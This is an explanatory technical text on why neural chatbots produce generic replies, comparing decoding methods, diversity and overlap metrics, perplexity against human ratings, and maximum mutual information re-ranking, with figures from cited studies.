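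They concluded that the mode is "essentially arbitrary" because it has so little probability. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also rejects the mode as a summary of a model but looks for what causes bad modes. Low probability cannot be the whole cause, since each specific reply in the toy corpus has a probability of only 2% and would still be a good answer. The empty translation, like "I don't know", can follow almost any input, and it can be the mode with only a little probability if each good alternative has even less.

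People can rate the most probable text poorly even when length plays no part. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had the language model GPT-2 continue short openings by exactly 30 tokens. People then rated 100 continuations that covered a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, and the most probable continuations often repeated themselves or copied the opening. Fewer than 0.5% of random samples had a log-probability above that point. Random sampling would therefore rarely produce a continuation in the range where ratings fall, whereas an exact search for the most probable continuation would produce one.

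Evidence from dialogue is more mixed. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov and Miller, 2018) compared greedy decoding with beam search, using a beam of 5, on the same chatbot. People held about 50 conversations with each version and scored them from 1 to 4. After scores were corrected for harsh and lenient judges, the averages were 2.30 for greedy decoding, 2.70 for beam search and 3.37 for human partners. The more thorough search had found replies that were both more probable under the model and better liked.

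However, the beam-search version also blocked repeated phrases and adjusted for length, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of search. In one greedy conversation the chatbot said "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking", which the block would have prevented. Kulikov and Miller had also settled on a small beam because larger ones did worse in early trials. They noted that human replies had an average log-probability of −42.95, far below the −7.26 of beam-search replies, and took this as a sign of a weak model. But a perfect model would show a gap too, because each human reply is one of a great many possible replies.

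### Random sampling has its own faults

If a model had learned the true probabilities, random samples from it would read like human text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that samples from GPT-2 did not. When the model continued web pages by up to 200 tokens, its unrestricted samples drifted off the subject and contained invented words such as "umidauda". They blamed the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together get too much probability. In GPT-2 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, unrestricted sampling gave the most varied text and received the lowest ratings of the methods in common use.

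The loss helps to explain this tail. As Zhang and colleagues point out, training makes sure that good text gets high probability but does much less to keep bad text from getting it too. If a model gives 1% of its probability at each step to tokens that make no sense, the loss rises by only 0.01 nats per token. But a random sample of 200 tokens would have only a 13% chance of containing none of these tokens. For a ten-token reply, the chance would be 90%, which may be why the short film replies that Serban and colleagues sampled were more coherent than long passages from GPT-2.

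The same arithmetic applies to empty translations. Giving one a probability of 0.1% adds only about 0.001 nats per sentence to the loss, so training does little to remove it. The proper-scoring argument guarantees good samples only from a model that reaches the lowest possible loss. A model can come very close to that loss and still have a worthless mode or incoherent samples.

Sampling lowers quality in translation as well. A single random translation from Eikema and Aziz's models averaged 25.9 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search scored 29.4. On test texts, many from outside the training domain, the gap was wider, with scores of 22.4 for sampling and 28.6 for beam search.

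Chatbots that sample their replies can also produce rare, unwanted ones. He and Glass listed hostile replies, such as "no one will help you", and searched for messages that would make their chatbots produce them. For about 10% of the replies on the list, they found a message that made the reply's words at least as probable as those of typical human replies. Greedy decoding produced very few of the hostile replies.

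*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) concludes that changing the decoding method alone cannot fix what likelihood training got wrong. It reports that sampling also failed to produce good text in tasks where the input largely determines the output. Jiang and de Rijke made a similar objection to chatbots that vary their replies by feeding a random number into the network. In their view, the variety comes from the randomness, and the underlying model is no better.

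### Decoding methods between the two extremes

Most later methods keep the randomness of sampling but restrict it. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens at each step. Temperature sampling divides the network's scores by a number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below one favours tokens that were already likely.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p. Suppose p is 0.9 and the candidates for the first word of a reply are "I'm" (0.40), "Nothing" (0.30), "Just" (0.15) and "Why" (0.10), with the last 0.05 spread over thousands of other words. The first three add up to only 0.85, so the method adds "Why" and draws from these four in proportion to their probabilities. After "I don't", where "know" may have nearly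 all the probability, the set could contain only that word.

The table shows their results for GPT-2. Perplexity here measures the model's uncertainty about its own output, and the best score is the one closest to the human figure. Self-BLEU measures how much separate texts overlap, so lower values mean more variety. HUSE combines human judgements with the model's probabilities to measure how hard it is for a classifier to tell the output from human text, so higher is better.

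| Text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Texts stuck in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94% | – |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
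| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Nucleus sampling did best overall, though top-k with a large k was close. HUSE gives scores near zero to any method that rules tokens out completely, so the researchers mixed 10% of the original distribution back in for these two methods. Zhang and colleagues later compared methods at equal levels of variety, using more than 38,000 paired ratings. The common methods were about equally good when the output was varied, and nucleus sampling was ahead only when the settings left little randomness.

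*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) explains why cutting off unlikely tokens works. It proves that a suitable threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in real text. This removes nonsense, but "I don't know" is real text, so it is always kept. Applied to whole replies in the toy corpus, a nucleus of 90% would raise the share of "I don't know" only from 10% to 11%. A temperature of 0.5 would square every probability before rescaling and raise the share to 36%. Lowering a chatbot's temperature for coherence can therefore make generic replies more common.

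Diverse beam search makes the candidate replies differ from one another. Kulikov and Miller tested a related method, iterative beam search, which repeats the search while excluding anything close to what earlier rounds explored. In one conversation, most of the 15 candidates from ordinary beam search began with "do you like animals?", while the iterative candidates also asked about food, hobbies and hair colour. Across all conversations, the share of distinct word pairs among the candidates rose from 0.12 to 0.41. But the chatbot still picked the most probable candidate, so the share hardly changed among the replies that users saw (0.69 and 0.68). The human score hardly changed either (2.70 and 2.67).

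Eikema and Aziz changed that final choice by using a version of minimum Bayes risk decoding that draws 30 random translations and keeps the one most similar to the others on average. It scored 30.2 on METEOR for the held-out sentences, slightly above the 29.4 of beam search. An odd output such as the empty translation is not chosen because it resembles nothing else in the set. In dialogue, such a rule could group the toy corpus's 20 ways of saying "I'm going home", if its similarity measure gave high scores to replies with the same meaning. When the replies have little in common, it might well choose a bland one, and the translation results don't rule that out.

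A much cruder remedy, setting a minimum reply length, had the largest effect on human ratings. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) tested this on a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on Reddit discussions and then on smaller sets of conversations. Beam search could not end a reply before it reached the minimum. Judges read conversations that the chatbot had held with itself and chose which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. With a minimum of 20 tokens, the chatbot won 83% of comparisons against the version without a minimum. With a minimum of 5, it won only 52%, which could be chance.

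The difference remained when people talked to the chatbot. In comparisons with conversations between two people, judges preferred the chatbot 21% of the time with standard beam search and 49% of the time with the minimum length. The minimum length ruled out a bare "I don't know" and raised the average reply from 9.5 to 21.3 tokens, compared with 18.0 for human replies in those conversations. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens did as well as beam search with the minimum length, splitting the judges 50 to 50. Part of the gain may reflect a liking for longer replies, since the judges were rating how engaging the speaker was, and a reply of 20 tokens can still be generic.

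### How the blame divides

Chatbots repeat the same generic reply so often mostly because of decoding. With greedy decoding, a model trained on varied replies from film subtitles gave one identical reply a fifth of the time. Judges clearly preferred people's replies to the Reddit chatbot's, but changing only the search made their preferences roughly even. Even Li and colleagues, who blamed the likelihood objective, trained their models with the ordinary loss and applied their alternative objective only when choosing a reply.

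Jiang and de Rijke argued in the other direction, that replies with little variety cast doubt on the probabilities the model has learned. But even the best model of the toy corpus gives a dull reply the highest probability, so dull replies are weak evidence of bad training unless replies sampled from the model are dull too.

Training is more to blame for the poor quality of the alternatives. When a chatbot samples its replies, a model that makes little use of the message will give irrelevant ones, and a model with too much probability in the tail will give incoherent ones. These faults are part of why designers chose the most probable reply. Better training would make sampling safer, but a designer who wants fewer generic replies than people give has to change either the loss or the rule that picks the reply.

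## How is variety measured, and does a lower loss mean a better reply?

Researchers who change the loss or the decoding method need to know whether the replies have improved. Reading thousands of replies is slow, so they mostly use automatic scores. Some measure how varied the replies are, and others measure how closely the replies match what a person said. Either kind of score can rise while the replies get worse.

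### Three meanings of variety

"Variety" can mean that a text doesn't repeat itself (variety within a text), that a chatbot answers different messages differently (variety across messages), or that it gives different replies when it is sent the same message again (variety across samples). Suppose someone asks three chatbots the same two questions on Monday and again on Tuesday.

| Chatbot | "What are you doing?" | "Where are you?" |
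|---|---|---|
| A | "I don't know" on both days | "I don't know" on both days |
| B | "Cooking, cooking, cooking" on both days | "Upstairs, upstairs, upstairs" on both days |
| C | "I don't know" on Monday, "No idea" on Tuesday | "I don't know" on Monday, "No idea" on Tuesday |

Chatbot A's replies vary only within a text, and chatbot B's vary only across messages. Chatbot C never repeats a word within a reply and changes its reply from day to day, but on any one day it gives the same answer to both questions. Replacing B with C would increase variety within a text and across samples, but remove all variety across messages.

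The generic-reply problem is a lack of variety across messages. Greedy decoding and beam search also have no variety across samples, because they always give the same reply to the same message. Random sampling increases both kinds of variety, but more variety across messages doesn't always mean that the replies depend on the messages. A chatbot that drew its replies at random from a long list would nearly always answer two messages differently, without using either message.

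### The measures

The most common measure in dialogue research is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies divided by the total number of such sequences. The replies "I don't know", "I don't know" and "I'm going home" contain nine words, six of them different, so distinct-1 is 6/9, or 0.67. They also contain six word pairs, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 4/6, also 0.67. Li and colleagues, who introduced the measure to dialogue, divided the number of different pairs by the number of words instead, which would give 4/9, or 0.44. Published values of distinct-2 are therefore not always comparable.

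The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The formula is the same as for distinct-1, but TTR usually measures variety within a single text. The reply "Cooking, cooking, cooking" has a TTR of 1/3. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives a measure of repetition, seq-rep-n, which is one minus the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by its total number of n-word sequences. For the same reply, seq-rep-1 is 2/3.

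*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a set of tools for comparing text generators, introduced Self-BLEU. BLEU scores a sentence by how many of its short word sequences also occur in one or more reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each generated sentence against all the others and averages the results, so a higher value means less variety. If a chatbot gave the same reply to every message, its Self-BLEU would be 1.

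Zhu and colleagues trained several generators on 10,000 image captions. With sequences of up to four words, Self-BLEU was 0.583 for the model trained by maximum likelihood. It ranged from 0.606 to 0.848 for five models trained partly to fool a second network that tried to tell generated captions from real ones. The model with the highest Self-BLEU also had the highest BLEU score against held-out captions, 0.355 compared with 0.305 for the likelihood model. Ordinary BLEU cannot detect a lack of variety, because a generator that repeats one sentence from the corpus gets a perfect score, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out. The same paper notes that Texygen does not make clear how many sentences went into its Self-BLEU scores. The number affects the score because each extra sentence is another chance to find a match.

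Csaky and colleagues used two measures based on word frequencies. One of them, word entropy, measures how rare the words in a reply are. It is the average of −log₂ p(w), where p(w) is a word's share of the training data. Wei and colleagues applied the same measure to their shuffled translations. If "I" makes up 1/16 of the training words, and "don't" and "know" 1/64 each, "I don't know" has a word entropy of (4 + 6 + 6)/3, or 5.3 bits. Despite its name, word entropy does not measure variety, since a chatbot that answered "Twenty-five" to everything would still score high.

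The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the word frequencies in human replies and in the chatbot's. Suppose people say "yes" and "no" equally often, and the chatbot says "yes" three times out of four. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21 bits. Unlike distinct-n, this measure penalises a chatbot for using rare words too often.

| Measure | Value when replies are more varied | What it captures |
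|---|---|---|
| TTR of one reply | Higher | Variety within a text |
| distinct-n over replies to different messages | Higher | Mostly variety across messages, reduced by repetition within a reply |
| Self-BLEU over replies to different messages | Lower | Variety across messages |
| distinct-n or Self-BLEU over repeated replies to one message | Higher or lower, respectively | Mostly variety across samples |
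| Word entropy | No fixed relation | How rare the words are |
| KL divergence from human word frequencies | No fixed relation | How closely overall word use matches people's |

Researchers still use these measures. *PBBQ* (2025), a dataset for testing language models for social bias in Persian, reports its own variety with Self-BLEU and with TTR, which it calculates without very common words, such as the equivalents of "the" and "of".

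### Random replies pass the tests

To test their measures, Csaky and colleagues drew a random reply from the training data for each message in the DailyDialog test set and scored these replies as if a chatbot had produced them. The table compares them with the human replies and with those of a transformer at its lowest validation loss. BLEU-4 here measures overlap with the human reply on a scale from 0 to 1.

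| Replies | Word entropy | distinct-1 | distinct-2 | KL divergence | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8.39 | 0.049 | 0.362 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | 8.40 | 0.058 | 0.379 | 0.030 | 0.125 |
| Transformer | 7.30 | 0.029 | 0.149 | 0.330 | 0.119 |

The random replies match the human ones on word entropy and slightly exceed them on both distinct measures. This is expected, because they are human replies paired with the wrong messages, and none of the first four measures takes the message into account.

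BLEU-4 compares each reply with the one a person gave, yet random replies score slightly higher on it than the transformer's. On Twitter data, random replies also score higher than the transformer's on coherence (0.695 against 0.659), which is meant to detect whether a reply fits the message by comparing the average word vectors of the two. On the Cornell film corpus, the transformer's replies have higher coherence (0.671) than the human ones (0.655).

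High variety is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot is good. A score far below the human value, however, does show that a chatbot doesn't reply as people do. The transformer's distinct-2 is 0.149, less than half the human value on the same test.

The comparison has to use the same test set because distinct-n falls as the set grows and new words become rarer. Csaky and colleagues found that it declined even for human text. Their test set has 9,318 human replies averaging 14.1 words, or about 131,000 words in total. The transformer had a vocabulary of 16,384 words, so its distinct-1 on a text of that length could not exceed 0.125, even if it used every word. In a text of a million words, the limit would be 0.016.

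Reply length causes the same problem. Li and colleagues divided the number of different words by the total number of words to avoid favouring long replies, but this makes short ones look more varied. The transformer's replies averaged 8.6 words, or about 80,000 words in total. A distinct-1 of 0.029 means it used roughly 2,300 different words, compared with about 6,400 in the human replies. Its distinct-1 is 59% of the human value, but it used only 36% as many different words.

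More varied wording also doesn't guarantee that people will like the replies. On Twitter data, an older translation-based system had a distinct-2 of 0.351, compared with 0.107 for the neural network that Li and colleagues used as their baseline. Judges compared each with a third system and preferred the third system to both, by 0.29 points over the translation-based system but only 0.11 over the baseline. This suggests that the baseline's replies were better, though much less varied.

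### Different words with the same meaning

Counting words also can't distinguish different answers from the same answer in different words. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives two sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The other includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The wording varies in both sets, but only the first contains different answers.

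Tevet and Berant asked crowd workers to write many sets of both kinds, with varied wording in every set, and then checked which measures could tell the two kinds apart. Distinct-n did badly, neural networks trained to judge the similarity of sentences did better, and people did best by a wide margin. But people tended to rate a set of poor replies as less varied than it was, so Tevet and Berant had them rate the quality of a reply first and then told them to ignore quality when rating variety.

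Tevet and Berant also varied the temperature and other decoding settings of a language model. Measures based on word sequences followed these settings closely, although the same measures had failed to detect differences in content. The researchers concluded that the settings mostly change a model's wording and have less effect on its content.

Li and colleagues saw a similar result when they added a method for reducing word overlap to their system. It produced variations such as "I haven't a clue" in place of "I don't know" and did not improve performance. A chatbot that rotated through the toy corpus's 20 ways of saying "I'm going home" would score well on distinct-n even though all its replies meant the same thing.

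### Measuring the preference for "I don't know"

All of these measures need generated replies, so they combine the effects of the model and the decoding method. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) developed a measure of the model alone in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers follow certain maxims, including the maxim of quantity, which is to be informative.

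Relative Utterance Quantity (RUQ) compares the model's average log-probability per token for "I don't know." with that for the reply a person gave to the same message. The RUQ score is the percentage of messages for which the human reply scores higher. It is calculated mainly on the training data, on the grounds that a model should have learned the replies it was trained on.

A transformer trained on DailyDialog with standard settings had a RUQ score of 28.5%. For the other 71.5% of its training messages, it ranked "I don't know" above the reply it was trained on. Khayrallah and Sedoc then tried many combinations of settings and kept the one whose replies best matched several human replies to each test message. With those settings, the RUQ score rose to 95.3%, and distinct-2 rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

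The better settings used no dropout in the main layers, compared with 0.4 in the standard settings. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation, so removing it probably helped the model memorise its training replies. On test messages, where memorisation is less useful, the RUQ score rose from 12.2% to 35.7%, so the tuned model still favoured "I don't know" nearly two times in three.

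Human judges noticed little change. On scales from 1 to 5, average coherence rose from 3.5 to 3.8 and interestingness from 2.6 to 2.7, while human replies scored 4.0 for interestingness. When judges compared replies side by side, they chose the standard model's reply 36.3% of the time and the tuned model's 36.5%; the rest were ties. Both models used beam search, which may have picked other bland replies even when "I don't know" was no longer the most likely one.

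A RUQ score is useful for diagnosing why a chatbot is dull, but a higher score does not always mean that the model has learned the frequencies of human replies better. If all the replies in the toy corpus were equally long, a perfect model of it would score zero, because it would prefer "I don't know" to every specific reply. Khayrallah and Sedoc see this preference as a sign of a fundamental problem with the model, but here it matches the reply frequencies in the corpus. In real training data, where most messages have only one recorded reply, a model could reach 100% by memorising those replies.

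### Overlap with the human reply

Researchers borrowed most of their automatic measures from translation, where a good output usually shares many words with a human one. This assumption is weak in dialogue. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. The recorded reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", makes just as much sense but has a BLEU score of zero.

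To test the measures, Liu and colleagues showed volunteers 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu technical support, each with five candidate replies. One was a randomly chosen human reply, one was written by a person for that conversation, and three came from different chatbots. The volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated how closely each automatic measure's ranking of the replies matched the volunteers' ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

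On Twitter, BLEU with sequences of up to two words correlated best with the volunteers' ratings, at 0.36. ROUGE, which is common in research on summaries, reached 0.12. On the Ubuntu conversations, Liu and colleagues could not distinguish any measure's correlation from zero. The volunteers' ratings were consistent, with a correlation of about 0.95 between the averages from two random halves of the group.

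*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot competition that used F1 as one of its automatic measures. F1 scores a reply by the words it shares with the human reply. The organisers made up a sentence from frequent words in the training data, "i am you to do and your is like", and found that giving it in answer to every message scored 19.6, slightly more than the best of the 23 entries.

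Liu and colleagues found strong evidence against word-overlap metrics, but they did not test perplexity, because it does not give a score for each reply and some of their chatbots copied existing replies instead of generating new ones. Their results therefore don't show whether a lower loss means a better reply. Researchers sometimes cite the paper as evidence against perplexity anyway. Csáky, for example, cites it for the claim that BLEU and perplexity correlate poorly with human judgement.

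### Perplexity and human ratings

The best evidence that a lower loss means a better reply comes from Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked judges whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible but unspecific answer to "I love tennis", because it would suit dozens of other messages. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both sensible and specific. A chatbot's score is the average of its percentages of sensible and specific replies.

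The question about specificity matters because ratings of sense alone favour generic replies. Adiwardana and colleagues built a chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. They rated none of the simple chatbot's replies as specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. The volunteers in Liu and colleagues' study judged only whether a reply was appropriate, so they may not have marked down dull ones.

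Adiwardana and colleagues trained versions of Meena with different designs, sizes and numbers of training steps, and used the same decoding method for all. On a fixed set of conversations, differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in sensibleness and 94% of the variation in specificity. The relation was about as strong when people chatted freely with the models. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, averaged 72% across sensibleness and specificity, compared with 86% for people.

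So for Meena, a lower loss went together with less generic replies, as we would expect if some of the dullness comes from learning too little about how replies depend on messages. The finding also fits with decoding being important, because Meena didn't use beam search. It drew 20 replies at random and showed the most probable one. When Adiwardana and colleagues tried beam search on the message "Why do you like the ocean?", the top candidates included "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." and several near copies.

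Changing the decoding method also changed the ratings, even when the loss stayed the same. Drawing 20 replies instead of one raised the score by about 10 percentage points, but drawing 400 made the replies less sensible than drawing 20. Restricting each step to the 40 most probable tokens, along with a small change in temperature, raised the score from 72% to 74%. Adding a rule against repeating earlier turns raised it to 79%. Perplexity can predict ratings across models only if the decoding method suits them and stays fixed.

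The entry with the best perplexity did not win the ConvAI2 competition. In the final round, crowd workers chatted with each of six chatbots and rated from 1 to 4 how much they enjoyed the chat. Dinan and colleagues also counted how many of each chatbot's replies were unique.

| Entry | Perplexity | Unique replies | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 86% | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 97% | 2.68 |
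| Little Baby | – | 91% | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 83% | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | 53% | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | 98% | 1.60 |
| People | – | 99% | 3.48 |

The results give no perplexity score for the winner, so we can't tell whether it predicted human replies better than the runner-up. Among the four entries with a score, the best-rated chatbot has the lowest perplexity and the worst-rated has the highest. Only the middle two are out of order, and their perplexities differ by less than one point. Four entries are too few to establish a correlation, but their scores are consistent with the results for Meena.

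The number of unique replies predicted the ratings poorly. The worst-rated chatbot hardly ever repeated a reply, while the winner repeated itself more often than three of the chatbots it beat. Dinan and colleagues think the Hugging Face chatbot lost partly because it asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began 107 replies with a question word, compared with 12 for people. Neither perplexity nor a count of unique replies would reveal this fault, because it depends on how often the chatbot asks questions over a whole conversation. Dinan and colleagues concluded that automatic measures can separate bad models from good ones, but may not be able to rank models of similar quality.

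### One model before and after its lowest loss

These studies compare different models, most of which differ in how well they learned to converse. Such comparisons don't show whether a single model gets worse once its validation loss starts to rise. In the Meena study, Adiwardana and colleagues did vary the number of training steps, but they had noticed that the largest model could overfit and added dropout to prevent it. Their correlation therefore probably describes models that were still improving or close to their best.

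After the loss reaches its minimum, the loss and the reply can change independently. Suppose a model gives "Nothing" a probability of 0.60 as the first word of a reply, and gives "Cooking", the word a person used, 0.20. The loss on "Cooking" is 1.61. With more training, the model might become overconfident and give the two words 0.95 and 0.01. The loss rises to 4.61, but with greedy decoding the reply still starts with "Nothing".

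The most probable reply can also change with the average loss barely changing. If "I don't know" has a probability of 2.1% and "I'm cooking" has 2.0%, lowering the first to 1.9% changes the most probable reply from a generic one to a specific one.

A rising validation loss is weak evidence that the replies are getting worse. Csaky and colleagues found that most of their automatic metrics kept improving long after validation loss reached its minimum, but random replies also scored well on several of those metrics. Only human judges can show whether the later replies are better, by comparing them with the same model's replies at the minimum.

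## How does maximum mutual information penalise replies that fit everything?

Maximum mutual information (MMI) scores a reply by how much more probable it is after this message than after messages in general. "I don't know" is probable after almost any message, so it scores low even when it is probable after this one. Speech-recognition researchers had used the criterion since the 1980s. Li and colleagues adapted it to chatbots to replace the usual rule of showing the most probable reply.

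### Subtracting a reply's overall probability

Let S be the message and T the reply. The usual rule picks the reply with the highest log p(T | S). MMI starts from a different quantity, which compares how often S and T occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

log [p(S, T) / (p(S) × p(T))]

Because p(S, T) equals p(S) × p(T | S), the p(S) cancels and leaves log p(T | S) − log p(T). The average of this quantity over all pairs is the mutual information between message and reply. Li and colleagues added a weight, λ, that sets the strength of the penalty:

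score = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.10 after a message and 0.05 overall, while a specific reply has a probability of 0.02 after the same message and 0.0001 overall. The last column is for a garbled version of the specific reply.

| | "I don't know" | Specific reply | Garbled reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after this message | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
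| Probability overall | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| Score at λ = 0 | −2.30 | −3.91 | −9.21 |
| Score at λ = 0.26 | −1.52 | −1.52 | −5.02 |
| Score at λ = 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.69 | −1.15 |
| Score at λ = 1 | 0.69 | 5.30 | 6.91 |

With no penalty, "I don't know" outscores the specific reply by log(0.10/0.02), or 1.61. The penalty lowers the score of "I don't know" by λ × log(0.05/0.0001), or 6.21λ, more than it lowers the specific reply's. The specific reply moves ahead once λ exceeds 1.61/6.21, or about 0.26. At λ = 1, "I don't know" scores log 2 and the specific reply scores log 200, because this message makes the first twice as likely as usual and the second 200 times as likely.

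The toy corpus of 100 messages has the same threshold, because "I don't know" is again 5 times as probable as a specific reply after a given message and 500 times as probable overall. MMI can therefore remove generic replies even from a model that has learned the human frequencies perfectly.

Maximum mutual information (MMI) only amplifies what the model has learned about the link between message and reply, so it cannot help a model that ignores the message. For such a model, p(T | S) equals p(T). The score becomes (1 − λ) log p(T), and "I don't know" still scores highest for every λ below 1.

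### Predicting the message from the reply

Bayes' rule gives a second form of the same score. It states that

log p(T) = log p(T | S) + log p(S) − log p(S | T)

Substituting this into the first form gives

score = (1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T) − λ log p(S)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it cannot affect the ranking. That leaves

score = (1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T)

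The new term, p(S | T), is the probability of the message given the reply. If the message in the example is one in 1,000 messages, its probability is 0.002 given "I don't know" and 0.2 given the specific reply, so the message is very hard to guess from "I don't know" alone.

With exact probabilities, the two forms would rank replies identically. In practice, each form needs a second network, either one that estimates p(T) without the message as input or one that predicts messages from replies. These networks make different errors, so the two forms can rank different replies first.

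### From formula to chatbot

The first form can produce ungrammatical text, because subtracting λ log p(T) raises the score of any improbable reply. In theory, a λ below 1 should prevent this, because an error that makes a reply equally less probable under both networks lowers the first term by more than it raises the second. But in the table, garbling the specific reply makes it 200 times less probable after the message and 1,000 times less probable overall, so the garbled version scores higher than the original once λ exceeds about 0.77.

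Li and colleagues found that their system did select ungrammatical replies, and that the errors tended to come late in long sentences. They therefore applied the penalty only to the first few tokens, up to a cutoff γ:

score = log p(T | S) − λ [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(t_γ | t₁, …, t_γ₋₁)]

The printed formula multiplies the probabilities by a weight of one or zero, which would make the product zero for any reply longer than the cutoff. The weights make sense only when applied to the logarithms of the probabilities. Early words largely determine the rest of a reply, so penalising a stock opening is often enough. The message also has less influence on later words, so a penalty there can do more damage. A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than the sharp cutoff.

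The difficulty with the second form is that the system can't calculate p(S | T) until the reply is complete, and it can't complete every possible reply. Li and colleagues therefore used beam search with the ordinary model to produce a long list of candidates, then re-ranked the list with both terms. The candidates are mostly grammatical, but re-ranking can't recover a good reply that beam search missed.

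Both forms keep the ordinary training loss and change only how the chatbot chooses its reply, so Li and colleagues could adjust λ without retraining. They also added a term for reply length and tuned the weights for the best BLEU score on separate conversations.

### Results on Twitter and film subtitles

The Twitter models learned from 23 million conversations, and the film models from OpenSubtitles. The Twitter test compared each reply with several human ones. Its designers had favoured interesting human replies, which put dull output at a disadvantage. The film test used about 2,000 pairs from scripts, with one human reply each.

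| Test | Method | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Beam search, 200 | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Greedy decoding | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Twitter | MMI, first form | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | MMI, second form | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Film | Ordinary model | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Film | MMI, first form | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.0660 |
| Film | MMI, second form | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

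On Twitter, the second form produced two and a half times as many different word pairs per word as beam search. On film dialogue, the first form produced nearly five times as many as the ordinary model. Li and colleagues thought the second form did worse on film dialogue because beam search had supplied mostly dull candidates. The thesis *Teaching Machines to Converse* describes the same film data but reports the two forms in the opposite order, with a BLEU of 8.26 for the second form, 7.60 for the first and 7.16 for the ordinary model. Both sets of results put MMI ahead of the ordinary model, but they don't show which form suits film dialogue better.

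For the question "How much time do you have here?", the ordinary film model produced "I don't know", while the first form of MMI produced "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." For "How old are you?", the top MMI candidates were "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four" and "Long". "Long" looks like the kind of error that a penalty on common replies makes more likely, since it is a rare reply that fits a slightly different question.

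The gain in human preference was smaller. Five judges compared each pair of replies for 1,000 Twitter messages, and favoured the second form by an average of 0.11 over beam search (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14) and 0.08 over greedy decoding (0.04 to 0.11). Li and colleagues told the judges to prefer replies more specific to the conversation, which is the quality MMI selects for. Judges who rated overall quality without that instruction gave MMI replies an average of 3.84 out of 5, but they did not rate the other systems.

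### When the candidates are too alike

Candidates from beam search often differ only in punctuation or a word or two, so re-ranking has little effect. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation*, changed the search to make the candidates differ more. Suppose the search extends the partial replies "he" and "it" to "he is", "he has", "it is" and "it has". Ordinary beam search might keep both continuations of "he". The diverse version ranks the continuations of each partial reply separately and subtracts a penalty that grows with the rank. If "he has" ranks second for "he" and "it is" ranks first for "it", "he has" loses more, and both openings are likely to survive.

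The test used film subtitles and re-ranked replies by a score that combined the probability of the reply given the message, the probability of the message given the reply, reply length and overall probability. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Length of the human reply | Ordinary beam | Ordinary beam, re-ranked | Diverse beam | Diverse beam, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.30 | 1.88 | 1.42 | 2.21 |
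| Up to 6 words | 1.59 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 2.75 |
| More than 16 words | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.68 |

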